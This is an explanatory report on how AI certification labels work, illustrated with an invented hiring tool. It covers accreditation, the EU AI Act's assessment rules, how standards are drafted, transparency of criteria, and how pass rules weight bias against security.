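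ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every kind of management system and contains nothing specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the catalogue entry for the British edition, explains that the certification bodies' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new market. The new standard does not apply to product labels, so meeting it does not show that a body can test a hiring tool for bias.

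An accreditation body examines the certification body's procedures, records and staff, and sends assessors to watch some of its audits. For its ISO/IEC 42001 project, UKAS was watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. An accreditation body does not repeat every audit or test the certified organisations' AI systems. It also does not decide whether a scheme's criteria are demanding enough, so a certification body can keep its accreditation while competently applying weak criteria.

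Assessors can also miss careless work when they watch only a few audits. If one in ten of a certification body's audits were careless and assessors watched four at random (both figures are invented), the chance that all four would be sound is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The assessors would have to watch 29 audits to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Auditors probably also take more care when watched. Reviewing old files helps, because nobody can improve a finished audit, but the files may not show what the auditor overlooked. Accreditation makes a low false-pass rate more likely, but it doesn't measure that rate.

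Accreditation also covers only the activities listed in its schedule. BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not extend to the AI assurance schemes that BSI launched in October 2026, so a buyer would have to look up each scheme separately. Buyers could easily assume that the accreditation covers these schemes too, because the same company name appears on all the certificates.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified organisation may not put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. If Fennick displayed an ISO/IEC 42001 seal beside a picture of its tool, a customer could complain to the certification body, which has to control how its clients use the mark.

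### How TRUSTe's checking failed

In 2006, a visitor to a website with a TRUSTe seal could have confirmed that the seal was genuine and still been misled about the site. TRUSTe was a real organisation with a public list of members, from which Edelman took the certified sites for the comparison described earlier. Those sites proved untrustworthy more often than the uncertified ones.

Companies that seek a seal may run more complicated websites, which have more ways of failing an automated test. To rule this out, Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. TRUSTe's members still did worse, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Edelman writes that the good result for the rival BBBOnLine seal also held among these sites. In the published table, however, BBBOnLine's coefficient for these sites is negative, though not statistically significant.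 Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the case for BBBOnLine is weaker than the paper's text suggests.

The study's safety tests did not examine privacy policies, which TRUSTe's rules covered. For those, Edelman cites a comparison of 200 sites by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who scored the policies by hand and found that certified sites allowed themselves more invasive data collection than uncertified ones.

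TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints. Edelman found a record of only two revoked certifications in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything, and none led to an on-site audit. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. The New York Attorney General's litigation later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

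Accreditation might have prevented some of this. An assessor could have compared the list of seal holders with the dates of their last reviews and found the annual rechecks that TRUSTe allegedly missed. The FTC announced its case in November 2014, almost two years after the period covered by its complaint ended. Each violation of the FTC's final order could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000. TRUSTe's criteria set no limit on email, so accreditation would have done less about Maxmoolah.com, a certified site where one sign-up brought 485 emails a week.

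A scheme's terms of use can also show whether it accepts responsibility for its label. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability for its listings.

### Public, non-profit and commercial awarders

Most people in the Swiss survey wanted a government or an NGO to award AI labels. There is also a good case for commercial awarders, and each kind of awarder has a mixed record.

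A public authority has legal powers that private awarders lack. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state body that runs a voluntary assurance scheme for AI and other new technologies. Other Maltese regulators can make its audits compulsory in their own fields, as the financial regulator did for cryptocurrency businesses and the health authority did for the national COVID-19 tracing app. A scheme with that backing can reach companies that would not volunteer. Three of the paper's six authors led the authority and two worked for KPMG, so they had an interest in making the case for the scheme, and the paper offers a rationale more than results. A government that hopes to attract technology companies may be reluctant to refuse them certificates.

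A government can shape a scheme without awarding the label. Arai and Jankovic's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* summarises the recommendations of an international working group on AI certification. The group wanted governments to state which social objectives certification should serve and to provide resources for it, because developers might otherwise pick the framework that suits them best. Public bodies could also prefer certified systems when buying AI, which would create demand for labels without a general legal requirement.

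Non-profit awarders have no shareholders who gain when more applicants pass. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of business associations, shows how such a body can be strict. An applicant first had to join a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The branch's staff were also close enough to know the business. This strictness slowed the programme's growth. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total, had a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

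TRUSTe was also a non-profit when Edelman collected the data in January 2006, but that did not make its checking rigorous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had helped to found TRUSTe, and another co-founder, Esther Dyson, later called it "a little too corporate".

Commercial certification bodies can work on a scale that BBBOnLine never reached. Besides the seven bodies close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, UKAS had 12 more applicants in September 2025, many with offices around the world. Such firms already have trained auditors and established procedures, and one that certifies hundreds of clients under other standards has a lot to lose if an AI scandal damages its reputation. That argument assumes that a firm will protect its reputation. But Edelman attributed TRUSTe's survival to users learning slowly, which lets an awarder rely for years on the reputation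 of its early members.

An awarder's legal form is therefore weak evidence by itself. An employer would learn more from how often the awarder refuses or withdraws certificates and from whether an accreditation body or regulator can stop it issuing them.

### When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

In the European Union, the AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and Article 43 sets out whether those systems need outside assessment before they go on sale and who must assess them. Where the law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, a certification body that a member state has examined and designated for the task. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows who assesses what under the amended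 Act, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
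| AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts | The provider or a notified body, depending on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

Fennick's tool belongs in the second row. If Fennick sells the tool in the EU, the company will check the tool and its own quality management against the Act's requirements and declare that they comply. The tool's CE mark will then be based on a first-party declaration, so an employer who wants a third party's judgement will still need a voluntary label. Where a notified body has taken part, its identification number should follow the CE mark.

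Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission can adopt common specifications when such standards are missing. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management. Until standards or specifications cover the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, a notified body must assess biometric systems. More standards will therefore reduce compulsory outside checking. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces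 the notified body that the provider would otherwise choose.

For products in the third row, a manufacturer that may assess its own toy or lift under the product law may still do so after adding high-risk AI, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a third-party assessment.

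A notified body's designation is as narrow as an accreditation. The amendment introduced codes for product laws, biometric uses and types of AI technology, and a body may assess only the types for which it holds a designation. The Commission must keep a public list of the bodies and their activities. Accreditation is not compulsory. A member state can use other documents to show that a body is competent, but the Commission and the other states then have two months to object instead of two weeks. A notified body's certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and can be renewed after a new assessment.

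Older systems may have had no assessment under the Act. A type of system that was on the market before the cut-off date can stay on sale without new certification unless its design changes significantly. So Fennick could have a reason to keep selling version 3 even when version 4 would be fairer.

The main argument for letting providers assess their own recruitment tools is that if there are too few qualified notified bodies, compulsory outside assessment will lead to long delays or hurried audits. The argument against it is that a rejected candidate has almost no way to detect a false declaration. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, but must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources.

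### Proposals for approving assessors

Britain has no equivalent of Article 43, and its government has concentrated on the quality of the assurance market. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government counted more than 524 companies in that market, of which a relatively small part were third-party assurance firms. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that the government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or having assurance firms accredited. According to *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation* by BABL AI, a commercial AI auditor, the government favoured starting with professionals and leaving the other two for later.

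The government promised a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, a skills framework and an innovation fund. BCS, the British professional body for computing, expected the consortium to spend its first year on the skills framework and a code of ethics. BCS had pressed for this approach and would be an obvious home for the new profession.

Starting with individuals makes sense while the methods are still changing, because a trained person can adapt and a certified process may lock in a poor test. But registration would reveal little about the firm that employs the auditor. A skilled and honest auditor will still miss faults if the firm allows two days for an audit that needs ten. The skills framework also faces a problem that Burges Salmon identified from the roadmap, which is that it is unclear what standards AI assurance should meet. The plan's political future is uncertain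 too, since GOV.UK now marks the roadmap as a paper of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026.

In the United States, several proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside assessors that would certify AI models against specific claims or requirements. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also lists alternatives. Some proposals would create a single testing organisation, while others would have a government body approve systems before release or place outside assessors inside AI companies. The centre's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal reviews.

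The centre objects to badly designed schemes. An assessor may examine the wrong risks or neglect the harms that hit people hardest. New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, which would apply to Fennick's customers there, seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A scheme could also protect AI companies more than the public, for example if a law gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits. The auditor in the second row of the earlier table passes 30% of non-compliant applicants, so 120 of the 660 certified systems would not meet the criteria. Under such a law, people harmed by any of those 120 systems would find it harder to win compensation than they would without the scheme.

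Competition between IVOs creates another risk, because a developer refused by one could apply to a less strict one. The EU AI Act addresses this by requiring notified bodies to tell one another which approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A single testing organisation would remove the choice, but any weakness in its tests would affect every system it certified.

Approving assessors also does not ensure that they have good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and sees little agreement on which risks matter most. An IVO assessing a hiring tool can at least compare how often the tool shortlists men and women, but for a general-purpose model it would first have to guess what people will use the model for.

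## Tracing where the criteria came from

An employer who has traced Fennick's label to its issuer should next find out who wrote the criteria, because accreditation does not cover them. Criteria usually come from a law, a formal standards body, the scheme owner or a panel of several interest groups, and each source tends to leave a different record.

| Origin | What an outsider can usually find | What is often missing |
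|---|---|---|
| Legislation | The text, earlier drafts, amendments and votes | Detail precise enough for an auditor to check |
| Formal standards body | A draft open for comment, and the final text, often for a fee | The drafters' employers, minutes and other people's comments |
| Private scheme owner | Whatever the owner chooses to publish | Rejected criteria and the influence of funders |
| Multi-stakeholder panel | Members' names, comments and replies, if the panel follows good practice | Who received no invitation, and what members agreed in private |

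Many schemes draw their criteria from several sources. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires at least an analysis of disparate impact, which compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Lam and colleagues, whose firm has carried out such audits, had to turn this law into criteria, and they added two groups that the law does not spell out. The audited company must have someone accountable for bias, and it must have assessed the tool's risks. They argued that an auditor cannot judge how rigorous the analysis is without knowing how the company did it. That is sensible, but it means that an audit firm decided part of what a "bias audit" involves. The firm published its criteria, so readers can compare them with the law to see which ones the firm added.

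### What to ask the scheme owner

The foundation that owns Fennick's scheme should be able to show an outsider:

- who drafted the criteria and who employed them at the time, including the clients of any consultants
- who paid for the drafting
- who could vote, what majority a decision needed and whether any group could block it
- the comments from each consultation, with the drafters' replies
- every earlier version, with the changes marked
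- which criteria the drafters considered and left out, and why

The reasons for leaving out a criterion are probably the hardest to get. Suppose an early draft contained a criterion on age discrimination and the final version does not. If the foundation explains that most employers hold no data on candidates' ages, a buyer learns that the label does not cover age because testing for it would rarely have been possible. Without an explanation, the buyer cannot rule out that a supplier on the drafting panel objected because its own tool would have failed.

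Sustainability labels, which EU law now regulates directly, offer a model for recording where criteria came from. ISEAL, a membership organisation for sustainability schemes, publishes codes of practice for scheme owners. *Standard setting code v5.0*, from 2010, covers keeping records, resolving complaints, identifying the groups with a stake in the standard and balancing their interests. It also covers public consultation, taking comments into account, decision-making, and the availability and revision of standards. In March 2024 ISEAL replaced its separate codes on standard-setting, assurance and impacts with a single one, under which scheme owners must write clear requirements that assessors can measure.

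ISEAL documented its own revision well. A steering group with members from different interests oversaw the work, and ISEAL published every comment from the first consultation (September to December 2022) and a summary of the feedback. When version 1.1 came out in September 2025, ISEAL added side-by-side comparisons with version 1.0. Readers can use these documents to check whether an objection led to a change.

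No AI scheme has to follow the ISEAL code. ISEAL's members are scheme owners themselves, so they have an interest in rules that suit them. Outsiders can still apply ISEAL's principles to other bodies. The Oxford Smith School's *Governing climate credibility* (2026) reviews five standard-setters, including ISO, using principles from ISEAL, the OECD and others. But a scheme could follow good drafting practice and still choose a poor test of bias.

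### From fairness to a test

To turn the principle of fairness in hiring into something an auditor can check, the foundation has to write a criterion, choose a measure and decide what evidence to accept. Equally honest drafters could make different choices at each step.

The people who write criteria for a fairness label first have to decide what fairness means. Freiberger and Buchmann drew up six main criteria and 18 sub-criteria for certifying the fairness of language systems, using the research literature and interviews with 14 experts. Four experts thought of fairness as conditional statistical parity, under which a tool selects men and women with the same relevant qualifications equally often. Five favoured counterfactual fairness, under which the decision about a candidate would be the same if the candidate's sex were different. Six spoke of inclusiveness, and one expert held all three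 views.

The choice of experts also matters. Twelve of the 14 worked on language technology in the private sector, and the researchers interviewed no one in the role of job applicant. Four interviewees said that certification should not put small companies at a disadvantage. Readers can check this because the paper identifies by number the interviewees who raised each point. Few certification schemes document the origin of their criteria this clearly.

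Suppose a rival scheme uses counterfactual fairness instead of the foundation's comparison of shortlisting rates. Its auditor submits pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. Fennick's tool could give both CVs in every pair the same score and still shortlist far fewer women, for example because it marks candidates down for career breaks. It would then pass the rival's test but fail the foundation's. The rival's test also measures only part of counterfactual fairness, since a woman who took a career break might not have taken one had she been a man.

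Two schemes that compare rates can also disagree. In the invented records below, 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied for jobs through Fennick's tool last year.

| Test | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shortlisting rate is at least 80% of men's | 250 shortlisted | 210 shortlisted | 84%, pass |
| Women's interview rate is at least 80% of men's | 100 interviewed | 70 interviewed | 70%, fail |
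| Shortlisting rates do not differ significantly (5% level) | 250 shortlisted | 210 shortlisted | p = 0.03, fail |

There are good arguments for each test. The tool itself does the shortlisting, whereas employers decide whom to interview. But candidates care about getting an interview, and the tool's ranking may influence the employer. Lam and colleagues let the audited company choose which outcome to test, but the company must justify its choice to the auditor.

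The significance test depends heavily on the number of applicants. If a small employer's tool shortlisted 25 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, the women's rate would be 68% of the men's, so the tool would fail the 80% test. It would pass the significance test, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A drafter might choose the significance test to avoid falsely accusing small employers, or the 80% test to avoid overlooking discrimination.

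Drafters must also decide which groups to compare. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply. The tool shortlists 40 people from each group except Black women, of whom it shortlists 28. Women overall are shortlisted at 85% of the men's rate, and Black candidates at 85% of the white candidates' rate, so the tool passes both comparisons. But Black women are shortlisted at only 70% of the rate for each other group. The New York law requires figures for combinations of sex and ethnicity, and a scheme without them would miss this disparity.

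A scheme must also decide whether to set a pass mark. The main criteria that Lam and colleagues derived from the New York law require a company to disclose its impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most favoured group, but set no minimum ratio. A company whose tool shortlisted women at half the men's rate could meet the disclosure criterion by reporting that fact, though the tool would fail the foundation's four-fifths criterion. Disclosure leaves the judgement to employers and the public, so it helps only if they read the figures.

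The last choice is what evidence to accept. One scheme may accept Fennick's own spreadsheet, while another requires its auditor to watch Fennick repeat the calculation or to redo it from the original records. If a third of applicants did not state their sex, the auditor has to exclude them or accept estimates, perhaps based on first names, and the two methods can give different ratios.

Standards bodies face the same difficulty. James Davenport, who leads the working group for a draft European standard on bias in AI, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. His slide had the words "help welcomed" beside the heading for the section on measures of bias.

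A scheme owner should publish all these choices because people cannot infer them from the word "fair" on a label. The Swiss interviewees, for example, misread "fair user interaction".

### Who writes the European standards

Davenport's group belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Once such a standard is harmonised by a reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The drafters can therefore settle in practice much of what the law left open, such as how representative a data set must be.

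Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), tried to identify these drafters. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who seemed to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM. The certification company DEKRA had two people on the list.

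Industry has a majority only if consultants count as industry, since corporations alone made up 38%. Corporate Europe Observatory included consultancies because their staff need not disclose which clients they represent. The count is also incomplete. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and if there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them. Depending on who those 57 were, the share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%. Consultants who want AI clients have an obvious reason to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who does.

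In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most of the participants. A year later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half the experts. The two counts may be compatible if many consultants called themselves independents and so were no longer counted as industry. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, everyone outside the corporations made up 62%. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the questionnaire's results are on a password-protected platform. Even Commission officials with access can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

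Corporate Europe Observatory overstates one of the secrecy rules. It quotes the committee's code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. In the fuller wording given in the Commission's reply, this ban applies when participants use information that is not in the official minutes, and disclosure is allowed with consent. The rule therefore mainly stops people from reporting who said what. But CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so outsiders still cannot easily find out who took part.

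Counting participants is also a poor way to measure influence. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and each forms its position in its own committee. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society, and on the Dutch one, 30 of 52 came from industry. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries make the same point in a meeting, then realising they all had the same line manager. Four organisations that receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment take part but cannot vote. According to an officer on one national committee, about 20 people really follow the work and at most five write the text.

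### The case for industry drafters

The Commission replied that companies have the technical knowledge needed for drafting and are the standards' main users. It rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under such rules, nobody who works for an AI provider could help write AI standards. This is a strong objection to excluding industry, but a much weaker one to publishing experts' employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that publishing them would require assessing the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

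Groups outside big business also have more influence than their numbers suggest. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment on a draft during a public enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. The Commission assesses each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

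Consensus rules limit any one group as well. In standards work, consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point, so Microsoft and IBM cannot outvote consumer groups in the drafting. But the same rule allows a company that opposes a strict limit on bias to keep objecting until the others settle for a recommendation or a documented procedure. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying had often had this effect at ISO and IEC because "requirements cost industry a lot of money".

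According to the same expert, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited it at the international level and was also the editor of the European project. Other members objected that the standard deals with organisations, whereas the Act deals with products. After a delay of more than a year, the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. The European process therefore started from a text that industry had largely shaped, but did not simply accept what industry wanted. An employer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should bear in mind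 that the standard was written mainly to manage risks to the certified organisation.

The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* proposes a "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws, though it describes the present system as working well for product compatibility and basic health and safety. The change would make it clearer who is responsible for decisions about rights, but it would also require many more qualified officials. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, it used about a dozen people, who found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the drafts fitted together.

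### Criteria behind a paywall

Most standards bodies sell their standards. A rejected candidate who wants to know what ISO/IEC 42001 required of Fennick has to buy the text, and so does a journalist who wants to check the company's claims.

On 5 March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-588/21 P that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It also ruled that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure, since people should be able to read the law that applies to them. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had brought the case after the Commission refused to release some of these standards.

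The dispute has since moved to how the standards are developed. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that it did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. In February 2026 it added that the ruling covers a standard only once its reference is in the Official Journal. On the Commission's reading, drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and it must withhold them because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. At that time, the Official Journal listed no standards for the AI Act.

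The Court did not decide that question, as European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Court's ruling dealt with finished standards and took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions.

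Under the Commission's reading, the public gains a right to see a standard only when it is too late to influence its content. Before then, people depend on the public enquiry, which opens a draft to comment but does not reveal who wrote it or what the drafters rejected. The ruling also does not cover private schemes, or international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 that have no reference in the Official Journal. The foundation could publish Fennick's criteria now, without a court ruling. If some come from a standard it may not reproduce, it can describe in its own words what each requires and what evidence the auditor accepts.

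### Publishing criteria without publishing the test

One argument for keeping criteria secret is that applicants who know them can game them. Fennick, for example, knows that the foundation compares shortlisting rates, so it could add a few women to the bottom of each shortlist, where employers seldom look. That would raise the women's shortlisting rate to 84% of the men's and leave their interview rate at 70%, as in the earlier table.

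Secrecy would do little to prevent this. Companies applying for certification learn what auditors look for from their first audit, from consultants and from one another, so secrecy mostly hides the criteria from outsiders and puts new applicants at a disadvantage. If the criterion is public, a job applicants' group can spot the loophole and ask the foundation to examine interview rates or shortlist positions as well. Lam and colleagues require public criteria because readers cannot interpret a pass without knowing what the auditor tested. They leave it to trained auditors to judge whether a company is trying to game the audit.

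The objection is much stronger when it concerns test items, the cases an auditor uses to check a criterion. Suppose a scheme's published criterion covers pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's first name, and allows a tool to score the two CVs differently in at most 5% of pairs. The auditor tests 200 pairs, so a tool passes if it scores the two CVs differently in no more than ten. If Fennick had those 200 pairs in advance, it could adjust its tool until it passed, even if the tool still scored the two CVs differently in 10% of all other pairs. With 200 pairs that Fennick had never seen, the same tool would have less than a 1% chance of passing. In both cases, the scheme can publish the criterion, the pass mark and the method for making the pairs.

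A scheme must also limit repeated attempts. If Fennick could take the test ten times without improving the tool, each time with fresh pairs, its chance of passing at least once would be about 8%. It could do much better if the auditor reused the same pairs, because it could learn from its failures. The auditor should therefore replace the pairs after each attempt and record how many attempts each applicant makes. The scheme owner can publish retired pairs so that outsiders can check whether the CVs were realistic and the test was hard enough.

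## Working out how the criteria are weighted

An employer who knows every criterion behind Fennick's label may still not know whether the tool met them all, because that depends on the pass rule. Some pass rules allow a tool that fails every criterion on bias to earn the label through good security, while others require it to meet every criterion.

### The main pass rules

Most schemes use one of five pass rules or combine several. In the table, x is a system's score in an area, from 0 to 100, and w is that area's weight. The weights add up to 1.

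| Pass rule | The system passes if | Can a strength make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all | it meets every criterion | No |
| Weighted average | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … reaches the threshold | Yes, anywhere |
| Points with a threshold | its points add up to the required number | Yes, anywhere |
| Minimum in every area | each x reaches the minimum | Within an area, but not between areas |
| Veto criteria | it meets certain named criteria, as well as any other rule | Not for the named criteria |

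A points total can be the same calculation as a weighted average, with each area's share of the available points as its weight. But points schemes often offer far more points than an applicant needs, so applicants can choose which ones to collect.

A "meet all" rule is only as strict as its criteria. Because a single failure disqualifies an applicant, drafters have a reason to make each criterion easy. A long list also makes it more likely that an auditor's mistake will fail a system that should pass. If an auditor wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a system meets, and the mistakes are independent, a system that meets every criterion on a list of 35 has only about a 70% chance of passing (0.99³⁵).

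A minimum score in each area still allows trade-offs within that area. Suppose fair treatment has six criteria, one of which compares shortlisting rates for men and women. A tool that meets only the other five scores 83 for fair treatment, well above a minimum of 60, even if it shortlists far fewer women. If the scheme owner finds that unacceptable, the shortlisting criterion has to be a veto.

Averaging works badly when the areas protect different people from different harms. A candidate whom Fennick's tool rejects because she is a woman gains nothing from its excellent encryption. Trade-offs can be reasonable in other ratings, such as one of a building's energy use, where good insulation can make up for an old boiler because both affect the same bill.

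### Two systems and one threshold

Suppose a scheme has 12 criteria on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair treatment. These counts come from the Swiss Digital Trust Label, but the scores and pass rules below are invented. If each of the 35 criteria counts equally, the areas have weights of 34%, 23%, 26% and 17%.

| | Security | Data protection | Reliability | Fair treatment | Average with equal criteria | Average with equal areas |
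|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 83.1 | 78.75 |
| System B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With a pass threshold of 80, both systems pass and A scores higher if every criterion has equal weight, but A fails if every area has equal weight. A scheme owner could truthfully describe either method on its website as "we weight everything equally", so a buyer needs to ask whether that means criteria or areas. If the scheme requires at least 60 in every area, A fails under either weighting because it scored 40 for fair treatment.

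Under the first weighting, A could have scored as low as 22 on fair treatment and still passed. A system with perfect scores in the other three areas would pass even with a zero on fair treatment, since its average would be 82.9. If the threshold is 80, a system can score zero in any area with a weight of 20% or less and still pass, provided it does well enough elsewhere.

A scheme owner who wants to limit trade-offs without forbidding them can multiply the scores instead of adding them. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which penalises uneven scores. When the criteria are weighted equally, A's result drops from 83.1 to 79.8 and narrowly fails, while B's stays at 80.

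### Finding the weights at which the result flips

To find out how much a result depends on the weights, start by subtracting the threshold from each score. A is 15 points above 80 in security, 10 above in data protection and reliability, and 40 below in fair treatment. It passes if

15·w(security) + 10·w(data protection) + 10·w(reliability) ≥ 40·w(fair treatment)

Next, vary the weight of fair treatment and keep the other three areas in their original proportions of 12 to 8 to 9. A's average over those three areas is 92.07. The result flips where

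w(fair treatment) = (92.07 − 80) / (92.07 − 40) = 0.232

So A passes if fair treatment counts for less than about 23% and fails if it counts for more. The scheme owner could raise its share above that level without announcing any change in the weights. If the owner added three criteria on fair treatment and A again scored 40 for that area, A's average would fall to 79.7.

The flip point moves if the relative weights of the other areas change, within limits given by the inequality. A passes if fair treatment counts for less than 20% and fails if it counts for more than 27.3%, however the owner divides the remaining weight. Between those figures, the result depends on how much of the remaining weight goes to security, A's best area.

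Trying every possible set of weights also tests the result. If all divisions of the weight among the four areas are equally likely, A passes 53% of the time, so its label would depend almost as much on the scheme owner's choice of weights as on the system. B passes with any weights, but only just. If an auditor took one point off its score in a single area, B would fail under every weighting that gives that area any weight.

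### B Lab's move from points to minimum requirements

B Lab, a non-profit organisation that certifies companies as "B Corps" for their social and environmental performance, recently stopped letting companies make up for a low score in one area with a high score in another. Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes* explains that companies previously needed 80 of 200 points across five areas, with no minimum in any of them. If each area had offered 40 points, a company with full marks in two areas could have passed with no points in the other three.

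In April 2025, B Lab (2025) replaced the points with requirements that every B Corp must meet in seven areas, including climate action, human rights and fair work. Its main reason, given in *Bigger. Bolder. B Corp-ier*, was that companies had been able to "offset" poor performance in one area with excellent performance in another. The change followed a consultation that began in December 2020 and, according to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification* (2025), brought in more than 26,000 pieces of feedback from 67 countries.

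EU law also played a part in the overhaul. A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification* links it to a directive that requires verification of sustainability claims. According to Linklaters, companies that wanted to use the B Corp mark on products sold in the EU had to certify under the new standards before 27 September 2026. The overhaul was therefore probably not motivated only by a desire to stop offsetting, and the legal deadline is not evidence of which pass rule works best.

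A drawback of the new rule is that companies that used to advertise a high score no longer have one. B Lab considered an "exceeds" category but left it out, arguing that meeting the bar is impressive enough and that the focus should be on collective impact. Those are weak reasons for withholding information from buyers. A scheme can refuse the label to anyone who misses a minimum and still publish the scores of those who pass.

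B Lab also disqualifies any company that earns 1% or more of its revenue from activities such as gambling, tobacco or weapons. The other requirements increase with a company's size and may increase with its risks, so two B Corps that have both "met all the requirements" may have met different ones.

### Weights that nobody calls weights

A scheme that assigns no weights can still make some areas count far more than others, most obviously by including more criteria on them. Security has a long history of technical standards, so drafters can easily write twelve criteria on it. Fairness is harder to turn into tests, so they may write only six. The resulting weights reflect how easy the criteria were to write, which has little to do with how much harm a failure would cause.

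Overlapping criteria have a similar effect. Suppose Fennick installs one system to control who can open candidates' files, and it meets three criteria on security and two on data protection. That system earns 14% of the total score, nearly as much as all six criteria on fair treatment combined.

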